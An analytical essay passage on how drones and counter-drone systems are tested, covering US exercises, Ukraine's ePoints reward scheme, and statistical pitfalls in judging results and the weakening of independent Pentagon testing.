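Two drones failed this way in June 2025. Congress had funded Project Artemis to find out whether the United States could quickly buy a one-way attack drone that withstands jamming. DIU chose four companies from 165 proposals, and two of them brought prototypes to the Army's Yukon Training Area, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Alaska Trial Exposes GPS Jamming Vulnerabilities in U.S. Attack Drone Programs* (2025). A range crew acted as the opponent, first jamming satellite navigation with noise and then transmitting false positions. AeroVironment's Red Dragon lost its bearings after about 90 seconds and crashed. Dragoon's Sender flew about 50 yards past its target.

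The article lists causes that engineers could act on. For example, the software for rejecting false positions was built on the assumption that only one would arrive at a time, so it failed when several did. But the article's details deserve less trust than its basic result, because it is unsigned and says that early-summer temperatures in interior Alaska rarely rise above 45 degrees Fahrenheit, when June afternoons there are often around 70.

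A buyer can learn more from two failures than from two successes, for the same reason that a few failures end a sequential test. Suppose a company claims that its drone gets through jamming 95 percent of the time and a skeptic says 50 percent. Each success multiplies the odds that the company is right rather than the skeptic by 1.9, and each failure divides them by ten, so it takes four successes to outweigh one failure.

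Exercises also tend to be easier than war. Crews have rehearsed, company engineers stand nearby, and regulators limit the jamming. A drone that fails in an exercise will probably fail in combat, and even one that succeeds may fail there. Organizers and companies are also more willing to publicize successes, so failures are usually less likely to become public.

Some failures are weak evidence. A prototype may fail because of a loose connector or because its crew had an hour of training, and neither reveals much about the finished product. In a two-sided exercise, one side's failure is the other side's success, so generous umpiring can produce both. The battalions' losses at Hedgehog are therefore weaker evidence than Red Dragon's crash, which did not depend on an umpire's judgment.

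### An attack on a Florida airfield

Operation Clear Horizon, in September 2025, came closest to a full rehearsal of a real attack. That June, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine had struck bombers at Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks nearby. Soldiers of the 10th Special Forces Group staged a similar assault at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, using what they had learned in Eastern Europe. The defenders were counter-drone troops from across the services with a week of training on the equipment, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026).

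The attackers' main advantage was variety. They flew ordinary commercial drones, drones with directional antennas or frequency-hopping radios, and drones on fiber-optic cables. The drones ranged from Group 1, which weigh up to 20 pounds, to Group 3, which can weigh more than 1,000. The attackers also controlled drones over the cellular network, which let operators in Colorado attack targets in Florida, a first for the US military.

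That last method undermines the defense of stopping the pilot, because a base security team can't catch someone more than a thousand miles away. Brigadier General Matthew Ross directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which the Pentagon created in August 2025 to coordinate its work against drones. He told CTC Sentinel (2026) that his team tries to stop the pilot first, and described a recent case in which a team tracked down a ground control station at a base and caught the operator.

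Ross said the exercise helped set the task force's priorities. The defenders had no good way to combine data from scattered radars, so neighboring bases couldn't pass a drone's track to each other. The task force also concluded that it needed cheap interceptor drones against small attackers and had to focus more on long-range ones. Neither Ross nor the Pentagon has published how many drones got through. A count for each type of control link would show whether to spend first on countering fiber-optic drones, cellular ones or something else.

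### Swarms in California and on Salisbury Plain

U.S. Africa Command has released only a little more about CURTAIN CALL, which launches a "curtain" of defensive drones at an incoming attack once a human operator approves. Engineers ran the second test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory from 27 April to 1 May 2026, against a single drone and then several at once. Weiler (2026) reports in *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* that the system tracked the coordinated attack and responded faster than in the first test in February.

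DroneXL, a drone news site, noted that the command gave no number of interceptions and no cost per interception, so the drones can be described as "tracked" but not "defeated". The difference is large. Even a defense that had a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, would let at least one through in about two-thirds of ten-drone attacks.

Cost matters as much, because the curtain uses up to 25 drones, according to DroneXL, which also reports that a Ukrainian interceptor costs $2,000 to $4,000. If 25 defenders cost $1,000 each and one launch used them all up to stop five attackers, each interception would cost $5,000. The command reported that it had found technical limitations but did not say what they were. It described the setting as controlled, and the natural next step would be a test against an attacker who is free to react.

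In trials reported in June 2026, Australian, British and American soldiers spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain in England testing drone swarms under AUKUS, the three countries' defense partnership. They launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier trials. The swarm divided an area into sectors, searched the woods and sent images back to the operators, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The department reported near-constant rain but did not mention an opposing force.

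The AI models improved during the trial as soldiers confirmed or rejected the software's detections, and the three countries could exchange retrained models in the field. This learning is fast, but it is incomplete if soldiers check only the images the software flags, because they correct its false alarms and never see the vehicles it missed. Somebody also has to search a sample of the unflagged images.

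Retraining on the same woods also risks overfitting, as repeated contests do. The assessed missions at the end of the trial would test the final model more fairly if they took place in a wood that supplied none of the training images. An opposing force could make the test harder still by moving its vehicles and cutting new camouflage each night.

### Sixty-seven tests and no comparison

Between September and December 2025, the services, combatant commands and research offices ran 67 counter-drone tests. Ross told Defense One that he couldn't see the data in a way that allowed informed comparisons between systems tested in different places.

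Putting all the results into one spreadsheet would not have solved this. Suppose two radars each faced 100 drones, most of A's on an open range and most of B's in a forest:

| | Open ground | Woods | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82% |
| Radar B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67% |

Radar B performs better than radar A both on open ground and in the woods, but A leads by 15 points overall because its test flights were easier. An analyst who received only the totals would buy the wrong radar and could not detect the mistake from those figures.

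A usable common record therefore has to describe each flight, and at a minimum it should contain:

| Entry | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software version | A result applies only to the version tested |
| Each attacker's size, speed and control link | A radio detector can't find a fiber-optic drone |
| Terrain, weather, light and permitted frequencies | They have to compare like with like |
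| Whether attackers followed a script or chose their own moves | Beating a script is easier |
| Every attempt, including canceled ones | Without them, success rates are too high |
| An independent log of where each drone really was | A company's own data can't reveal what its sensor missed |
| Times of detection, decision and interception | They show which step was slow |
| False alarms per hour | A sensor that always sounds the alarm detects everything |
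| How a "kill" was decided: impact, instrument or umpire | These differ in reliability |
| The crew's training and any help from the company | Ordinary units will have less of both |

In March 2026, JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, issued common test guidelines meant to keep data out of "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws*, 2026). It later released the full unclassified version (Department of War, *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria*). The same month, the United States and Britain agreed to develop common data standards, which the task force will build into the requirements for its equipment marketplace (Scher, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*, 2026).

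Flytrap 5.0 was the first exercise to apply the test guidelines. According to Scher (2026) in *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*, an Army team used instruments to collect data on more than 20 systems. V Corps, which runs Flytrap, counted more than 50 technologies there, so many of them may lack comparable results.

Warden, an Army event in Virginia in May 2026, handled independent logging well. Seventeen companies tried their equipment against more than a dozen types of drone and submitted their own findings. Army experts then compared these findings with the drones' actual flight paths, according to Feeney (2026) in *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology*. Beth Ferry, who directs the Army center behind the event, said there were "no failures" for the companies, only chances to improve. That approach encourages companies to bring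 unfinished products, but the comparison is useful only if the record still shows when a system failed.

Comparing systems requires repeatable tests under controlled conditions, while finding out whether they work requires uncontrolled ones. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), which presents a similar method that a European team wrote for police and security agencies, treats these two needs as conflicting. It proposes ten standard scenarios, which the team tried out in Greece, Belgium and Spain. At a Canadian test range, companies even request the types and numbers of red-team targets in advance, according to the Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template*. This helps an engineer who wants to check one function, but it removes surprise. An exercise can include both controlled and uncontrolled flights, provided that the organizers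 label them in the record and nobody averages their results together.

### AI agents and the Falcon Peak purchases

U.S. Northern Command runs Falcon Peak, a series of counter-drone experiments. The 2025 event simulated drone attacks on a base at Eglin for two weeks (DroneXL, 2025). The second event of 2026 lasted a month, ending in late September, and its sites included Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

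JIATF-401 put the results into a central store that it calls a "tech arsenal" and used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to sort and compare them. Ross said he can, for example, ask in plain English for a radar that detects small drones at one to four kilometers and costs no more than $15,000, and the software will search ten years of tests and return a table ranked by performance, according to Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*.

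This is a sensible use of AI, since the alternative is a staff officer reading hundreds of reports in different formats. The ten-year span is a danger because the common guidelines date from March 2026. Nearly all of the older tests measured different things in different ways, and a ranking that mixes them can repeat the mistake with the two radars. Ross acknowledged that the tool is "only as good as the data that goes into it". It would be safer if each row of the table listed the number of flights and the conditions. Analysts could also answer a few questions by hand to check whether the agent gives the same ranking, and reword the questions to see whether the ranking changes.

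Ross said the task force would choose what to buy in "days, not weeks". He wants to reward companies that came at their own expense, which is fair, but the schedule leaves no time to fly the winners again. A second flight is the simplest way to correct for the winner's curse. The task force could keep to this schedule by buying a few units of each leading system immediately and making the larger order depend on a second test.

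It also puts a badge on products in its marketplace that perform as the seller described, Ross told CTC Sentinel. Sellers who exaggerate do not get the badge, but each seller sets its own standard. A radar advertised with a one-kilometer range earns the badge if it reaches one kilometer, while a better radar that reaches three kilometers does not if it was advertised at four. Buyers need to see the measured range next to the badge.

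### Contests between troops

Contests between military pilots produce little data on equipment and are valuable mostly for what the pilots learn from one another. At the Drone Crucible in December 2025, Chief Warrant Officer Scott Carpenter of the National Guard told Herlick that he had learned details as small as which antennas other units used.

The Army's first Best Drone Warfighter competition, in Huntsville, Alabama, in February 2026, had three parts. In the first, pilots raced identical drones through an obstacle course, so the result measured skill. In the second, teams of two brought their own equipment. One soldier flew a reconnaissance drone to find the most important targets in a group of plywood vehicles, and the other flew attack drones into nets that represented those targets. The third part judged drones that soldiers had designed themselves. The competition did not include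 jamming, but Colonel Nicholas Ryan, who led the event, wants to add it (Wright, 2026, *Media Roundtable with Col. Nicholas Ryan*).

Ryan said the point was to learn how the best operators and squads had become the best. The organizers are asking, for example, whether good pilots also play video games. They will have to ask the losers as well, because finding that 80 percent of the winners play would mean something only if a much smaller share of the other competitors did. They also want to know how quickly flying skills fade, which would require testing the same soldiers again after a month without practice.

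Captain Kathryn Tenefrancia's brigade had trained about 30 operators and aimed for about 100 by the end of the year. She found the practice range especially useful because operators from every unit were there with their drones. Regardless of who won, she could compare how other units trained and adjust her own program.

In Top Drone, pilots are to fly drones from the Gauntlets and Swarm Forge, so the contest could show how those drones perform with operators who did not help choose them. Lawrence reports that the drone association that runs it also planned a contest in Germany for November 2026 and invited Ukrainian special operators. The Ukrainians would be better opponents than most American units can find at home.

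Nathan Ecelbarger promised closed reporting of results, which will spare pilots embarrassment and may make units more willing to enter. But units can't copy tactics they never hear about. The association could keep the scores private and still send every competing unit a description of the methods that worked and those that failed.

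## War as the test: adaptation and data in Ukraine and after

Soldiers who play the enemy in an exercise follow safety rules and lose nothing when a trick fails. A wartime enemy chooses when and where to attack, uses weapons the defenders have not been told about, and may mass-produce a counter to a defense that works. Combat is the only trial with a real adversary, so it exposes weaknesses that exercise organizers did not think of.

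War is also a poor experiment because commanders send their best crews where the fighting is worst, and nobody assigns drones to units at random. A drone with a good record may have had good pilots, an easy sector or a week of clear weather. The data also favor successes, because crews film their hits as proof, while a drone that loses its link over a forest usually leaves no useful record.

Leaving failed strikes out of the data can reverse a ranking of drones. If crews launch 1,000 type A drones and hit 300 targets, and launch 400 type B drones and hit 200, an archive of successful strikes will hold more videos of A, even though B hit 50% of the time and A only 30%.

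### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's military units compete for points in the drone war through the Army of Drones Bonus program, known as ePoints. A unit earns points for each confirmed hit and spends them at Brave1 Market, an online shop for drones, ground robots and jammers. Brave1, the government's defense-technology agency, came up with the competition, which began in 2024. The Defense Ministry publishes a ranking of units by points, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

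To claim a hit, a unit uploads video to DELTA, the military's shared digital map of the battlefield (Al-Majdalani, *Gamified War in Ukraine*, 2026). Each claim needs at least two videos, typically the attack drone's footage up to impact and a surveillance drone's footage of the result (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, 2026).

The second video is a safeguard because the attack drone's own camera shows only that the drone got close to its target. But a crew with no surveillance drone overhead may earn nothing for a good strike, so the count favors well-equipped units. Brave1 took over checking hits and assigning points in 2025, UNITED24 Media (2025) reported. Because Brave1 runs both the shop and the scoring, it has little reason to look hard for inflated claims. An outside audit of a random sample of claims would be a cheap check.

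The government classifies the point values, but officials and reporters have disclosed some. UNITED24 Media published the first set in April 2025, and NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* repeats later ones from The Times. The figure for prisoners comes from *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025).

| Result | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 points in April 2025, 12 after September 2025 |
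| Soldier wounded | 8 points |
| Soldier captured | 120 points |
| Drone operator killed | Twice the value of an infantryman, since April 2026 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 points in April 2025 |
| Jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone hit | Five times the value of a propeller-driven Shahed, since December 2026 |

In April 2025 a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, cost 43 points, so a unit had to kill eight infantrymen to buy one. After the reward for each infantryman doubled to 12 points, four would be enough if the drone's price stayed the same. If the reward for a tank also stayed the same, it fell from the equivalent of nearly seven infantrymen to just over three, which made infantry relatively more rewarding targets.

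Ukraine's National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). At that rate, a point is worth about $115, and a unit earns about $1,400 in equipment for killing an infantryman and nearly $14,000 for taking a prisoner.

Units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year, and more than 400 of them received about 500,000 items. Purchases with points have totaled about 5 billion hryvnias (roughly $114 million) a month since spring 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів* (2026). These purchases supplement central supply, so a unit that earns few points still receives drones.

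Manufacturers can see live statistics for their products, including their rank, the number of completed missions and the units that use them most, according to *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026). The ministry has also begun to use effectiveness data, including ePoints, to decide which drones the military needs, according to Glavcom's *Військовим збільшать винагороду в системі єБали*. Unless those data include failed launches, the ministry could mistakenly buy type A.

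### Did the points change behavior?

The ministry doubled the points for infantry in September 2025. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told The Washington Post that battlefield conditions had forced the change. Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was relying on small groups of infantry.

The casualty counts then rose. Drone teams in the competition killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). Drones struck more than 33,000 in December, according to ArmyInform's *Record ‘ePoints’* (2026), and more than 35,200 in April 2026, by the Defense Ministry's count. According to Kyiv Independent (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, said the higher points had worked.

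Much of that rise could have happened without the bonus. The ministry raised the points for infantry strikes because Russia was already sending more infantry forward. Russian losses also tend to rise in fall and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. An increase in competing units would also raise the total. The Guardian reported 400 units, up from 95 in August, though UNITED24 Media had counted more than 400 participants that summer. Higher points also give crews a reason to film and report strikes they would previously have left unrecorded.

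The ministry could have separated these effects by giving the new point values to a randomly chosen half of the units a month before the rest. Any large difference between the two halves would have come from the points. The second half would have lost a month of extra income, a small loss for learning whether such an expensive program works as intended. The ministry changes the values often, so it could try this next time.

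Some evidence doesn't depend on the counts. In *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, soldiers said that infantry units without full drone teams created them to earn equipment. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies the Russian military at the Institute for the Study of War, said the rewards encourage units along the whole front to go after harder targets, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania ha repartido 181.000 drones y robots* (2026).

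The unwanted effects are hard to measure. Al-Majdalani warns that crews may crowd onto high-scoring targets that other teams are already attacking, as Goodhart's law would predict, but he gives no count of wasted drones. Oleksii Arestovych, a former adviser in the Ukrainian president's office, alleges in Strana's *Е-баллы ведут к военной катастрофе* that crews fly 20 or 30 drones into one wrecked tank and receive credit for each. He cites soldiers he had talked to, so the accusation is second-hand, and he is a hostile critic. If the videos carry a time and place, the ministry could quickly check the allegation by searching for wrecks that appear in several claims.

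Russia pays bonuses in cash, which gives individuals a stronger motive to cheat than in Ukraine, where a soldier who fakes a hit has to fake two videos and gains only equipment for the unit. Russian air-defense crews have shot down their own side's drones and presented them as Ukrainian, according to Russian war channels quoted in Digi24's *Soldații ruși își doboară propriile drone*. Some reportedly stuck Ukrainian symbols on the wreckage.

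The ministry added a multiplier in March 2026 for new ways of using unmanned systems. UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated* says the multiplier is meant to find effective tactics sooner and spread them, which is close to Swarm Forge's aim. But a crew earns points only when it succeeds. If a familiar method hits half the time and a new one hits one time in five, the crew gains by experimenting only if the multiplier exceeds 2.5. Awarding a few points for a well-documented failure would encourage more experiments and fill the biggest gap in the data.

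### Infantry, supply lines and Rubicon

The most serious complaint is that Ukrainian crews have been hitting the wrong targets. In Babel's *Бойові командири сперечаються, чому просідає фронт*, Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company of volunteers in the Ukrainian army until summer 2025, says crews concentrate on infantry because those strikes look good on video and produce the desired statistics, while nobody attacks Russian supply lines 10 to 40 kilometers behind the front. He doesn't mention ePoints, but a system that rewards filmed hits on soldiers would encourage that choice of targets.

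O'Leary's counterexample is Rubicon, a specialist drone organization that Russia's Defense Ministry set up in 2024. Its crews hunt vehicles, communications posts and Ukrainian drone teams. A drone team that can't get batteries, food or replacement drones stops flying, and the infantry it protected becomes more exposed. Destroying one supply truck may therefore achieve more than several hits on soldiers, though it would look less impressive on a leaderboard.

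Oleksandr Karpiuk, a reconnaissance pilot in the brigade that included O'Leary's company, agrees about the aim but says that Ukraine lacks the crews and technology to achieve it. He also describes a good tactic that stopped working. In 2023, when his brigade was holding a sector near the village of Pervomaiske, winged scout drones watched Russian supply routes continuously while attack drones hunted for vehicles in an area of five to seven square kilometers.

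Russia then protected its rear with jammers on 1.3 and 5.8 gigahertz, the two frequencies most Ukrainian attack drones used to send video. It also trained crews that could intercept a scout drone within 15 to 20 minutes. The attack drones could no longer get through, and the brigade couldn't keep watch over the roads.

Russia, which had started using jam-proof drones on fiber-optic cables in 2024, meanwhile began striking Ukrainian supply routes with them. Skycutter's winning drone in the first Gauntlet also used a fiber-optic cable. Defenders can put up physical barriers over roads, but Karpiuk says this is harder than jamming. Ukraine eventually adopted cables too, so both sides had to defend against drones they couldn't jam.

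Terminal guidance is another way around jamming. Digi24 describes the Ukrainian Hornet, which uses AI to lock on to targets, as immune to existing jammers and able to fly up to 60 kilometers by day or night. The article draws on complaints from Russian war channels, which have no reason to flatter a Ukrainian product but may exaggerate the threat to get more equipment.

Rubicon's results therefore can't prove that Russia chooses targets better, because Rubicon's crews had cable-guided drones when many Ukrainian crews still depended on two jammed frequencies. A fair comparison would check whether Ukrainian units that had cable-guided drones still preferred to target infantry.

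The ministry seems to have accepted part of O'Leary's criticism. For 2026 it planned to tie points to strike range, to cut Russian supply lines and destroy drone crews, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. The double points for killing drone operators followed in April. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, supports the logic of that change. He said in spring 2026 that the fight was mostly between drone units trying to displace each other, and that killing infantry alone wouldn't win the war.

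Orders for fixed-wing attack drones, which can usually fly farther than copters, rose as much as sixfold during the first nine months of 2026. The increase is consistent with a move toward deeper targets, but it may also have happened because the drones improved.

### How long a cycle takes

The contest between Russian jet drones and Ukrainian interceptors has better-documented dates. Ukraine had learned to shoot down propeller-driven Shahed drones with interceptors that cost a couple of thousand dollars each. A jet engine roughly halves the time defenders have to react, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*. For example, if a crew needs 60 seconds to launch an interceptor and get it to the drone's height, cutting its reaction time from 100 seconds to 50 would make the interceptor 10 seconds late.

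An interceptor drone first shot down a jet-powered Geran on 30 November 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The interceptor was a STING, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets. By January 2026 Russia had finished preparing a newer jet drone, the Geran-4, for mass production. Ukrainian intelligence says the Geran-4 entered combat in May and describes it as a response to the interceptors, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine’s defence intelligence details Russia’s new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*. Ukraine had already shot one down in January, so May probably marks the start of regular use.

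A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said on social media that Russia launched five times as many jet drones in July as in June, and that by mid-August they made up as much as two-thirds of the drones in some strikes (Janes, 2026). In January a Ukrainian drone regiment had warned of large-scale use by the winter of 2026–27 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian air defence downs new jet-powered UAV armed with missile*, 2026). The surge came about half a year later, before winter had begun.

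On 4 December 2026 the Defense Ministry announced the fivefold points. It said that at first only aircraft could shoot the jets down effectively, but units now had several kinds of weapon that could do so systematically, including fast interceptor drones and automatic gun turrets, Ukrinform reports.

Ukraine's delivery figure comes from DOT-Chain Defence, a separate state marketplace described in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's army receives over 1.5 mln drones and other assets*. Hrytseniuk told RBC-Ukraine about remote control, which lets a pilot sit in a bunker far from the antenna that attracts enemy drones.

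| Change | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of an available item | Unit places an order | Item reaches the unit | 8 days on average |
| Geran-4 | Ready for mass production, January 2026 | Regular combat use, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Remote control of interceptors | Brave1 makes it a priority, mid-2025 | Standard practice, July 2026 | 12 months |
| Defense against jet drones | First kill by an interceptor drone, November 2025 | Several suitable weapons available, December 2026 | 12 months |

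Lieutenant Colonel Burkardt's claim that a drone's needs change every 45 days may well hold for radio frequencies, antennas and software. But the larger changes in the table took between four months and a year, even in a country fighting for its survival. Eight-day delivery speeds up only the last step, getting a unit weapons that a factory already makes, such as cable-guided drones to replace jammed ones.

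The share of time in which a tactic works, *a*/(*a* + *c*), also depends on the enemy's speed. If jet drones had the advantage from May to December, Ukraine took about 210 days to counter them. Against an opponent that slow, a side that needs 90 days to field its next idea would have a working tactic 70 percent of the time, and one that needs 10 days would have one 95 percent of the time. In the earlier example, where the enemy adapted in 30 days, the same improvement tripled the share. Shortening the cycle helps much less against a slow opponent, so a military should estimate the enemy's cycle time before it accepts more risk to shorten its own.

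Russia's jet drones are still the best evidence that fielding defenses quickly matters. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia now makes about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. At that rate, Russia would build 12,000 drones in the time gained by fielding a defense four months earlier. The share of jet drones shot down each month would show how much of the problem the new weapons have solved, but that figure is missing.

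The ministry raised the points only after units had weapons capable of scoring them. This avoided offering a reward no unit could earn, but announcing the bonus in May might have led crews and manufacturers to work on the problem sooner.

The fivefold value could also lead a crew to choose the wrong target. A crew with one interceptor left might have a 60 percent chance of hitting a propeller drone and a 15 percent chance of hitting a jet. With one point for the propeller drone and five for the jet, the expected scores are 0.6 and 0.75, so the crew has a reason to chase the jet. If the two drones would do equal damage, that choice is worse for the city under attack. The bonus is worthwhile only if practice against jets quickly raises the 15 percent hit rate.

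### From strike video to training data

Verification leaves Ukraine with a large collection of videos in which someone has confirmed what the drone hit. Ukraine and its partners train AI models on these videos, which form a data set in DELTA, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). Units hit 820,000 targets in 2025, including 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, hi-tech.ua reports. If every claim had two videos, that would be more than 1.6 million clips for the year.

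A confirmed clip is only partly labeled. A verifier may record "tank, destroyed", but training software to find tanks also requires the tank's position in each picture, so a person usually draws a box around it. Drawing one box in ten frames of each clip, at ten seconds a box, would take about 44,000 hours, or 22 years of full-time work for one person. Software can propose the boxes for people to correct, which is much faster but makes it easy to overlook a vehicle the software missed.

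The collection also overrepresents targets. Nearly every clip contains one, whereas a drone on patrol sees mostly empty fields. If a model found 95 percent of targets and raised a false alarm on 2 percent of empty pictures, then in 10,000 pictures with ten targets it would find nine or ten of them and raise about 200 false alarms. Developers therefore need hours of video with nothing in it, but ePoints gives crews little reason to save any. Developers also need footage of decoys, civilian cars and friendly vehicles, which is probably rare in an archive of successful strikes.

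The point values also affect what crews film. When infantry became worth twice as much, crews had more reason to film infantry, so the next model's training data would contain more soldiers and relatively fewer trucks. A model trained on footage collected under the 2025 point values would be weakest on the supply vehicles that the ministry wants to hit in 2026.

Moving such a model to another front adds problems. Fields and tree lines in eastern Ukraine look nothing like a desert or a harbor. A vehicle that glows in thermal video on a cold Ukrainian night may almost disappear in a desert on a hot afternoon, when the sand can be as warm as its engine. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and armies elsewhere still use the same types, so a model can't identify a tank's owner from its shape alone.

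Developers can estimate how much accuracy a model will lose before they send it abroad. They can train it on data from every sector except one, test it on the excluded sector, and repeat this for each sector. If a model finds 90 percent of vehicles in familiar sectors but 60 percent in unfamiliar ones, it will probably do worse still on another continent. Developers would then have to collect and label local images and test again, losing much of the head start that Ukraine's data gave them.

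### Foreign companies at the front

In July 2025, Brave1 began offering foreign companies access to the front under a scheme called Test in Ukraine. A company sends its equipment, trains Ukrainian crews (usually online), and receives reports on how the equipment performed. RBC-Ukraine reports that Airbus also plans to test its technology in Ukraine.

A foreign company that tests its drone in Ukraine faces jamming that no American range may legally produce and an enemy trying to make the drone fail, but it has little control over the conditions. Crews at the front will drop an awkward drone after two flights, for good reasons, and the company may never learn whether the product, the training or the sector was at fault. It can ask that the same crews alternate its drone with one they already trust, on similar missions. Even 20 flights of each would identify a drone that fails most of the time.

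The results are also private, so a company can advertise its product as tested in combat after a trial that went badly. Buyers should ask for the crews' report, the number of launches and the dates. A test from before the Russians jammed 1.3 and 5.8 gigahertz would be a poor guide to how a radio-controlled drone would perform today.

### Task Force Easy

The United States is trying to build the same ability to adapt without the same front line. Colonel Michael Penn commands Task Force Easy, a new unit that is meant to improve small drones and ground robots, starting with first-person-view attack drones. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Penn described American forces as slower and less effective than their enemies at adapting new technology. He said in October that the goal is "adaptation dominance", meaning an organization that learns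 and updates faster, rather than a large purchase of drones.

Task Force Easy, which began under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, leads the Pentagon's work on Swarm Forge. It is also setting up a drone team to train troops, define current tactics, develop standards and help the Army's combat training centers evaluate new equipment. The work with the training centers may be the most useful part, because the centers have full-time opposing forces, which Swarm Forge's public events have lacked.

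The Pentagon has no established way to tell whether Penn succeeds. Its readiness reports count people, equipment and completed training. In *The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?* (Military Times, 2026), Nora Bensahel, a professor at Johns Hopkins, says such indicators "can't tell you anything about adaptability". A unit with all its drones and pilots could score perfectly even if it couldn't adapt when an enemy jammed its drones.

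A training center could measure adaptability directly. An opposing force would let a unit settle into a routine where, for example, 60 percent of its drone strikes succeed, then jam the unit's main frequency without warning. If success fell to 10 percent, evaluators would count the days until it rose back above 50 percent and record what the unit changed. Using a different surprise in each test would keep units from memorizing a solution.

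The result would partly measure supply, since even a clever unit can't recover without spare radios. Evaluators could give some units a stock of parts and the right to buy more, as Ukrainian units can, and compare them with units that have to wait for the normal supply system. If the first group recovered in four days and the second in forty, the Army would know that its purchasing rules were slowing recovery. If both took forty, it would have to examine training, or whether commanders let their pilots experiment.

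## What faster testing costs: audits, accidents and law

A unit can shorten its cycle by buying spare radios in advance, cutting paperwork or testing less. Testing less can lead to deaths, while buying spare radios only adds expense. American officials, auditors and lawmakers have argued since 2025 about how much testing the Pentagon can drop.

### When delay costs more than a defect

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, agrees with the Pentagon that weapons development is too slow. Its latest annual assessment covered 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs. GAO had already found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon struggled to carry out reforms meant to speed these programs up, and that development remained slow and linear.

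Delaying a useful system can also kill soldiers. Suppose a new jammer would save three soldiers a month in a war, and a full test would take four months. Waiting for the test would lead to 12 deaths. If there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 20 soldiers before anyone traced the cause, fielding the jammer untested would lead to two deaths on average, so skipping the test is the better choice. In peacetime the jammer would save nobody during those four months, so the test is worth the delay, but Hegseth's wartime footing for AI treats the two cases alike.

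Small disposable drones can fail often and still be useful, because a crew whose $5,000 drone falls into a field can launch another. But the Pentagon wants more than 200,000 of them, so even rare dangerous faults matter. If one in 10,000 exploded at launch, about 20 would explode next to American crews. Ruling out that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 launches without an explosion, more than any contest can provide. Engineers can instead build in two independent safeguards, such as one that arms the warhead only at full motor power and another that waits until the drone has flown 100 meters. If each fails one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000, and 299 trials without a failure can support the 1-in-100 rate for each safeguard. Testers then have to check that a single fault, such as a software crash, can't disable both.

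Somebody outside the program has to insist on such checks, because most people close to a new weapon benefit from favorable test results. The company wants orders, the program office wants its budget renewed, and a senior sponsor has promised results by a set date. Even rival companies have little reason to ask for a harder test, since an easy one makes every entrant look good.

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 because soldiers' M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. The Senate approved the office 91 to 5.

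### The test office after the cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shed most of its staff. He said that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the change would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In August 2026 members of both armed services committees complained in a letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), that the Pentagon had never provided an analysis to justify the decision. They give these figures, apart from the number of filled posts, which comes from Breaking Defense:

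| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 (106 filled) | 30 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per civilian | 2.5 per filled post | 5.8 per authorized post |

The workload per person more than doubled even though the list shrank. The last row is a rough guide, because the staff figures include administrators and leave out military officers.

Breaking Defense instead reports that the list had 173 programs before the order and that 90 were removed afterward. The lawmakers' version is more plausible, since 265 minus 90 is 175, and small additions or removals could explain the difference from 173. Some removals were harmless because the programs had merged or ended. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer needed.

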